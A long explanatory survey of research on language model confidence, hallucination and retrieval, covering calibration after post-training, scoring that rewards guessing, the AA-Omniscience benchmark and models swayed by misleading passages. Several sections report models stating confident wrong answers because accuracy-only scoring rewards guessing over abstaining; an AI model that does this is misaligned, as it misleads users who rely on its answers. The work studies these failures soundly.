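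For a generative system, adjusting only the reader's temperature reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 55.1% to 47.3%, while adjusting the reader and the search component together reduced it to 3.8%. For an extractive system, the ECE fell from 37.1% to 8.6% when only the reader was adjusted and to 2.9% when both were adjusted together. Adjusting each component separately worked less well than adjusting them together. The search component is trained on data in which a passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer string, even if the passage is about something else.

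The ranking improved much less. With the best method for the extractive system, the ECE fell to 2.4%, but the area under the risk-coverage curve fell only from 47.4 to 42.6. A perfect ranking would have given 26.7. The system's confidence now matched its average success fairly well, but it still could not separate most of the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Models that judge their own answers

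In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked models whether their own answers were right. The model first answered a question. The researchers then showed it the question and the answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability of "A" as its confidence, called P(True).

When the largest model tested, with 52 billion parameters, put the probability that its answer was true, called P(True), above 50%, the answer was much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further, especially with short answers. The probabilities were reasonably calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples, up to twenty of them. Without examples, they were usually close to 50%.

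Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The training target was the share of the model's 30 attempts at the question that were right. After training on TriviaQA, the largest model's AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.69 on programming tasks and 0.61 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, mostly because it was underconfident. Training on those kinds of tasks as well raised its AUROC to 0.88 on programming and 0.85 on last-word prediction. Like the error predictor for BERT, this method works best on questions similar to its training data.

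Knowing that one can answer a question is also different from knowing that a particular answer is right. For example, a model that picks a random number between 1 and 100 when asked for a composite number (one with factors other than 1 and itself) will be right about three times out of four, even if it can't tell whether the number it picked is composite.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, sampled ten answers from Google's PaLM model and counted how many matched its most likely answer. PaLM answered from memory. The table shows the results for questions from Natural Questions with a clear meaning and for a set that includes many ambiguous ones:

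| Source of confidence | ECE, clear | Coverage at 80% accuracy, clear | ECE, ambiguous set | Coverage at 80% accuracy, ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.141 | 44.2% | 0.316 | 17.4% |
| Agreement between samples | 0.103 | 45.4% | 0.120 | 26.2% |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.242 | 9.0% | – | – |

Agreement among sampled answers helped most when questions were ambiguous. "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" depends on which game is meant, and PaLM wrote down an interpretation before answering. The interpretation makes the text longer, which lowers the probability of the whole text. Counting matching final answers avoids this problem because it ignores the interpretation.

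Self-judgment did much worse than the Anthropic results might suggest. The models and prompts were different, so it is hard to say why.

Sampling multiplies the computation needed, although three samples were enough to reduce the ECE on the ambiguous set to 0.152. Counting exact matches also treats two wordings of the same answer as a disagreement, a problem that semantic entropy addresses by grouping answers by meaning. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will also appear certain.

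### What post-training does

Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into a chat model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' probabilities rose by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE. With both changes, the smaller Qwen model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

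These models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Attributing the answer to the user also made the models better calibrated. But the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will tend to reduce the calibration error. The benefit could be smaller for answers that a model chose itself.

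Kadavath and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the poor calibration of models trained on human preferences. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

Much of today's reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right answer, whatever confidence it expresses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way and tested it on competition math. Its accuracy and confidence rose, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models that received rewards only for correctness were the most overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated ones. One such reward is

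R = z − (c − z)²,

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 costs the model 0.21 on average, while stating 1.0 costs 0.30. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability.

A model may rarely state the confidence values it would need to learn. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three small reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning makes a response more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the average, but only if the model produces that response. The average training signal for a confidence value is the value's probability multiplied by the gap between its reward and the average reward.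 If a model states 0.3 only once in a thousand responses, training does very little to make 0.3 more likely, even when it would earn a much better reward.

When Wang and colleagues trained one of the models with the reward above, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model's confidence had mostly shifted between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

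Their remedy is to first fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values. The target for each response is the average of the success rate across all attempts at the question and the result of that response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of attempts succeed, a right response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. This improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also restore calibration after reinforcement learning.

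A model's internal vectors may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the vectors of several models, but this signal was almost unrelated to the part of the vectors associated with stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal greatly reduced the calibration error.

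### How well recent models state their confidence

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Larger models vary a lot in how far their confidence can be trusted. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reported on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer. Some questions could be worked out, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

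Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's older models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and about 0.12 with more.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question. Its actual score was better, so its confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini's actual score, but was right only 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer seems to have been better than Gemini at telling which answers were right. However,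 this was only one person, and the questions were designed to expose particular kinds of failure.

The technical report on GPT-4 included calibration results, but the developers of newer, more capable models may not have published comparable figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports of nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

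Most users never ask a model for a percentage, so they can judge its confidence only by its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" For 33.7% of the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. They answered the rest and got 52.0% of those answers wrong.

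Across the complete and incomplete versions of the questions, the models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging therefore identified wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Wrong answers to incomplete questions were only slightly more likely to contain a hedge than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% versus 22.3%), even though the models had to guess what the incomplete questions were about. The prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

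## Answers from memory, and scoring that discourages guessing

When a question comes without a passage, a model has to answer from memory, which always has gaps. When it lacks a fact, it can abstain or make up an answer, and which it does depends partly on how developers score its responses.

### Filling blanks in factual sentences

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested how many facts BERT had picked up in pre-training. Their test, LAMA, turns a fact such as Dante's birthplace into a sentence with a blank, "Dante was born in ___". BERT needs no fine-tuning for this because it learned to fill in blanks during pre-training. It ranks about 21,000 single tokens and scores a point if the correct one comes first.

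The table compares BERT large with a program that always gives the most common answer to each kind of question, such as the same city for every question about a birthplace.

| Kind of fact | BERT large | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as capitals | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| Many subjects share one answer | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Many-to-many | 24.3% | 22.0% |
| Place of birth | 16.1% | 4.6% |
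| Date of birth | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Common sense | 19.2% | 4.8% |

BERT did well on capitals, but it barely beat the program on many-to-many facts and did worse than it on dates of birth. Its wrong answers were usually of the right type. When predicting which company develops the Java toolkit JDK, it ranked IBM, Intel and Microsoft highest, and the correct answer, Oracle, was not in its top five. However, the probability BERT gave its first choice was strongly correlated with whether that choice was right.

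LAMA can underestimate what a model knows, because BERT might complete a differently worded sentence correctly. It can also overestimate what a model knows, because some answers are easy to guess. For example, one test sentence leaves out the location of the London Jazz Festival, which a model can guess from the name. *BERT-kNN* (2020) mentions a later version of the test that excludes easily guessed facts.

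### The same answer with "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences. BERT large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", with probabilities of about 61% and about 74% respectively.

When a sentence was negated, BERT's first choice stayed the same for 31% of the common-sense sentences, 42% of those made from SQuAD questions and 54% of the many-to-many facts. Sometimes the new choice made sense. For example, BERT named Toyota as the owner of Lexus, and Ferrari as a company that does not own it. But BERT's overall ranking of the candidate words changed little. In six of eight groups of facts, the correlation between the two rankings was 85% to 89%.

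Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for BERT to learn from them. They trained a new BERT to fill in blanks in an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only about 20% of new ones. After fine-tuning on sentences labeled true or false, it labeled every new sentence correctly. BERT could therefore learn negation, though it had not done so by filling in blanks.

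In *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019), BERT also failed to take account of negation in sentences such as "A robin is not a ___". The sentences come from a 1983 experiment that measured an electrical response in people's brains. This response occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and shows how unexpected the word was. As with BERT, "bird" registered as the more natural ending even after "not", although people recognise that the sentence is false when they have a moment to think.

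A single misleading word could also make BERT confidently wrong. Asked for the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, BERT gave the correct answer, Moscow, a probability of about 30% and Kiev about 20%. When Kassner and Schütze put "Kiev?" in front of the sentence, the probability of Kiev rose to more than 95%. The LAMA benchmark has no option to abstain, and they found no probability threshold that separated valid answers to the normal sentences from invalid answers to the negated ones.

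### From blanks to whole questions

Generative models can answer a question without anyone rewriting it as a fill-in-the-blank sentence. Petroni and colleagues report that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, answered only 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly without a passage or training on questions. T5, which had been fine-tuned on questions, did far better a year later.

As models improved, researchers began to study the kinds of falsehoods they produced. TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, measures how often models repeat false claims that people make, which they can learn from their training text. According to OpenAI, post-training reduces such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

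Models also make errors that nobody had written before. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why pre-training produces made-up facts

Kalai is the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 OpenAI paper that used this example. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It argues that a pre-trained model would make up facts even if its training text contained no errors.

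The proof relates writing statements to a simpler task, labeling statements as valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a labeler by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but wrong statements. They test the labeler on a mixture in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. The model's error rate when it writes statements is then

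error rate ≥ 2 × mislabeling rate − |V| / |E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements. To find δ, take all the statements that the model rates above the threshold. δ is the difference between how often the model writes these statements and how often they occur in the training text.

Suppose a model has to state a person's birthday and has learned nothing about it, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364 because 364 dates are wrong. Every date falls below it, so the model labels them all invalid. The only mislabeled date is the true one, but it makes up half of the test, so the mislabeling rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365.

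A model that always replies "I don't know", which counts as valid, never makes an error. The formula permits this because δ rises to 1. The model constantly writes something that, in this example, never occurs in the training text. Pre-training reduces this kind of mismatch, because a model predicts its training text better if it lowers the probability of a reply it overuses. People who write down a birthday normally know it, so the text contains many dates and few admissions of ignorance, and the model learns to write the same way.

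Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model lacks using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things that occur only once, the next observation has about a 20% chance of being something new. By this reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

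The full result is weaker than this rule of thumb unless there is a lot of data. For birthdays, it says that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. With 20% seen once and δ at 0, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples but 18.9% for a billion.

The theory also allows for errors unrelated to rare facts. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, which makes counting difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that fabricated references are also due to a poor model rather than rare facts, since most publications are mentioned in several places.

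### Tests that give abstention zero

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Of ten widely used benchmarks that OpenAI examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

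Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, and the other guesses, getting 8 right and 32 wrong. If only correct answers earn points, the guesser wins by 68 to 60. Something similar happens on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

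The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If an answer has a probability p of being right and an error costs L points, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L.

This is more than the zero points for abstaining only if p is above L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty therefore has to be

L = t / (1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score, 20% chance of being right | Expected score, 80% chance of being right |
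|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, and the *Nature* version has 3. In the earlier example, a penalty of 3 would leave the cautious model at 60 points and give the guesser 68 − 96 = −28.

Teachers have long used such penalties in exams. Kalai and colleagues build on this by proposing that the question itself state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The researchers would also include stated penalties in the main benchmarks instead of creating further specialized hallucination tests, because developers focus most on the main benchmarks.

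### An experiment with open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The questions in this part of the experiment did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, because the score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

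| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points and its error rate fell by 30. Most users would probably accept that trade, but the check would make all four models look worse on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

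When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so in that case the researchers used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The improvement there is less impressive, because a second attempt would be expected to help.

Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check. It raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 when the penalty was 1. But the models did not abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

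### Objections and replies

Several researchers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI replies that this applies only to pre-trained models that match their training text. A program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as a chatbot. Other theoretical work that OpenAI cites finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. So a useful model can hallucinate less by abstaining, but it gives up some answers.

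Even as models improve, their accuracy will never reach 100%, according to OpenAI, because some questions have no available answer. Web search may find many missing facts, but when it fails, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing.

The theory's definition of a hallucination is another difficulty. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that can occur in the kind of documents the model learns from. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer version avoids this by letting the researcher decide which statements are errors. It still assumes error-free training text, but this doesn't weaken the argument much, since errors in the text would probably make the model worse.

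The claim about incentives is harder to test than the mathematics. Accuracy scores certainly reward guessing, and developers plausibly choose methods that raise those scores. But the SimpleQA experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring. No models were trained under different scoring rules, so the experiment does not show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. The training studies described earlier, in which rewarding only correctness made models overconfident, are more direct evidence that scoring matters.

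Kalai and colleagues also mention, as a drawback of open rubrics, that users rarely state a penalty. A model might learn to abstain when the prompt sets a 3-point penalty for errors but still guess when the question comes without one. A test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use, but it requires the model to estimate how serious a mistake would be. The scoring also has no category between a plain answer and an abstention for a response such as "I would guess 1912".

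### Facts that a model has but does not use

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has learned the relevant fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tried to separate these errors from those caused by missing knowledge. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote descriptions that fitted both, except for one detail that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but add that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The model was given only the description and the two names, and had to choose. The researchers also asked it separately about the deciding fact for each scientist.

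The models ran with either little or much reasoning, and without web search. The table shows five of the eight combinations, with results for 2,925 questions:

| Model | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when it knew both facts | Wrong choices when it missed at least one | Share of wrong choices made despite knowing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, little reasoning | 24% | 19% | 40% | 61% |
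| Claude Sonnet 4.6, much reasoning | 6% | 3% | 29% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37% | 34% | 41% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, much reasoning | 10% | 6% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, much reasoning | 3% | 3% | 27% | 80% |

Across the eight combinations, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where it chose wrongly. When the researchers put the scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the two scientists when given the facts.

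Gemini's 80% in the last column is high mainly because it could recall both facts for about 98% of the questions, so few of its errors could come from missing knowledge. Knowledge still matters, because when Gemini lacked a fact, it was about ten times as likely to choose wrongly. Gemini also helped write the questions, so comparing its low error rate with the other models' may be unfair.

Hu and colleagues think that a strong association, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can override the detail in the description. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a preference for famous names alone does not explain the errors. The researchers could not inspect the training data or the models' internal workings, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

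They also found errors where the prompt contained everything the model needed. One of their examples is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

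Penalties for wrong answers may not reduce such errors much. They encourage a model to abstain when its confidence is low, but a model that follows a strong association may be highly confident even when it is wrong.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The company, which tests AI models, reports three numbers:

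- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining costs nothing.
- The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In November 2025, all but three of the tested models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score just above zero. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. The announcement gives that rate as both 26% and 28%.

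Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable. Even so, the best models have clearly improved. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its highest setting.

From these two figures, the share of wrong answers is 79 − 67 = 12%. Fable failed to give a correct answer to 100 − 79 = 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was about 12 / 21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. The remaining 9% of its responses were partial answers or abstentions.

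So Fable was wrong on only about one question in eight, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of all questions. It also answered fewer questions, perhaps because it had learned fewer of the answers. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, were all Fable's at different settings, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was no higher than 64. Given its hallucination rate, its accuracy was therefore at most about 66%.

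LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but that does not make it a good source of facts. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly, for example, it would have answered 7.6% incorrectly (8% of the other 95%), and its net score would be below zero.

The table sets Fable beside three invented models to show how the numbers can diverge:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
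|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Invented model A | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40 | 0% |
| Invented model B | 70% | 30% | 0% | 40 | 100% |
| Invented model C | 20% | 24% | 56% | −4 | 30% |

Models A and B have the same net score, although A never gives a wrong answer and B never abstains. Model C has a much lower hallucination rate than Fable but gives twice as many wrong answers, because it answers far fewer questions correctly. The share of wrong answers shows how often a model will mislead a user, and it can be calculated from accuracy and the net score. The hallucination rate describes what the model does when it fails to give a correct answer.

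The best model also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, Fable would score 79 − 36 = 43 points, slightly more than model A's 40. With a penalty of 9, Fable would score −29, far below A. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty, as the models in the SimpleQA experiment did.

A hallucination rate also depends on the test. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbes and explicitly allowed them to reply "NA". The share of responses that treated the species as real ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5's share was 2.5%, yet its hallucination rate in the first AA-Omniscience results was roughly 80% or higher, more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. An invented species may be easier to recognize as unknown than a missing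 detail about something real.

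## When retrieved passages mislead or conflict with memory

A system can fill gaps in a model's memory by searching for relevant text and giving it to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do company assistants that answer from internal documents. The answer depends on what the search finds and how the model uses it.

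### From search to answer

A typical system takes four steps:

1. Search: A program compares the question with the passages in a collection. Keyword methods look for shared words and give rare words more weight. Embedding methods turn the question and each passage into vectors and compare those, so they can match a passage that uses different words.
2. Ranking: The program sorts the passages by score and keeps the best few. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gives a keyword score and an embedding score equal weight and keeps the top five passages.
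3. Insertion: The program copies these passages into the prompt next to the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them.
4. Generation: The model writes its answer. The probability of each token now depends on the passages as well as on the model's parameters.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is true. The search scores measure how well a passage fits the topic, so a misleading passage can rank as high as a correct one, as Setiawan points out. The model can also ignore a correct passage, because its parameters still influence every token.

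Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, compared a small Mistral model with and without passages on two sets of questions that often require combining several facts:

| Questions | Passages | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | None | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue | Supplied | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | None | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | Supplied | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

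On HotpotQA, the retrieved passages turned many wrong answers into right ones. On MuSiQue, the share of right answers rose by 22 percentage points, but the share of wrong ones fell by only 4 because the model also abstained much less. So retrieval removes many errors caused by missing knowledge, but it probably adds some on questions the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

### When the passage contradicts memory

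In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) were among the first to measure what a model does when a passage contradicts something it has learned. They took questions that a T5 model answered correctly and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type, such as one place with another. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

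Their main measure is the memorization ratio:

M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

For a model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. Much of what looked like general knowledge was therefore probably answers recalled from fine-tuning.

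The ratio excludes answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and these were common. When a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it means "the crazy chicken"), the model's answer was "the oiled bird". Some altered passages were confusing. People asked to mark the answer chose the substitute 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answers in unaltered passages.

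Larger models relied more on memory, and so did models trained with poor retrieval. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. If the training passages often lack the answer, a model can learn to ignore them.

After the answer in the passage was swapped for a different one, an extractive RoBERTa model almost never gave the original answer, since the passage no longer contained it. But on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it picked some other wrong span at least 15% of the time.

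Adding altered passages to the training data nearly eliminated the problem, cutting the memorization ratio on familiar answers from 27.1% to 1.9%. Exact match on ordinary questions with new answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model had also become better at finding answers in the passages.

Later studies found that models follow the passage far more often. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave the model many passages instead of one. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), the model then answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. It still seemed to use memory to judge which of the answers in the passages was more reasonable.

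Xie and colleagues had a language model write fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, instead of swapping a name in an existing text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that models followed such passages 96% of the time. This suggests that the earlier models kept their answers partly because the swaps were crude. However, *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) notes that models given evidence for both sides tended to stick with what they had learned.

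A wrong passage can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *ClashEval* (Wu and Wu, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. When the retrieved content was wrong, the models abandoned their own correct answer more than 60% of the time, though less often when the content was very unrealistic. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which a newer model, GPT-5.2, had the same weakness. On tasks that call for the model's own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible information that contradicted that knowledge.

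The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least persuasive on facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is a problem because changing facts are a main reason to use retrieval.

### Which source should win

Whether these results are good or bad depends on what the model ought to do. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, hold that a relevant passage should "always take priority" over memory, because the world keeps changing. For example, if a model's training text calls Barack Obama the current president and a newer passage names Joe Biden, the model should answer "Biden". Longpre and colleagues take the same view, so they count "Germany" as a failure to use the passage. Wu and Wu want a model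 to reject a wrong passage, so by their standard "Germany" is the right answer.

A model that always follows the retrieved passage repeats any errors in it, and one that always relies on memory misses whatever has changed since its training. Sometimes the task determines which source to use, as when a tenant asks about their own lease and the answer should come from the lease. For a question about the world, the model has to determine whether the passage is newer than its training data or just mistaken, and a single passage without a date or a source provides little evidence either way.

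Even Longpre and colleagues make an exception for absurd passages, which a model may have good reason to doubt. When they replaced a date or a number with a name, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They suggest this tendency gives some accidental protection against crude misinformation.

Training a model to follow passages more closely may also make it more easily distracted by irrelevant text. Shaier and colleagues tested 15 systems and found that most of the more distractible ones were also more likely to follow a passage that contradicted their memory. They describe a proposal to have the model give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, so that the user at least learns that the sources disagree. Most methods do not do this, and *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) finds that they lean toward either the passage or memory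 instead of adapting to the case.

### Passages that do not contain enough

A search often returns text that is on topic but does not answer the question. Joren and colleagues define a passage, or set of passages, as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. For example, a text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

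Applying this definition does not require knowing the right answer, so a system can apply it while in use. For the same reason, a passage with a false answer can count as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition correctly to 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labeled. It classified the text supplied with more than half of the MuSiQue questions as insufficient, even though the dataset supplies 20 snippets for each.

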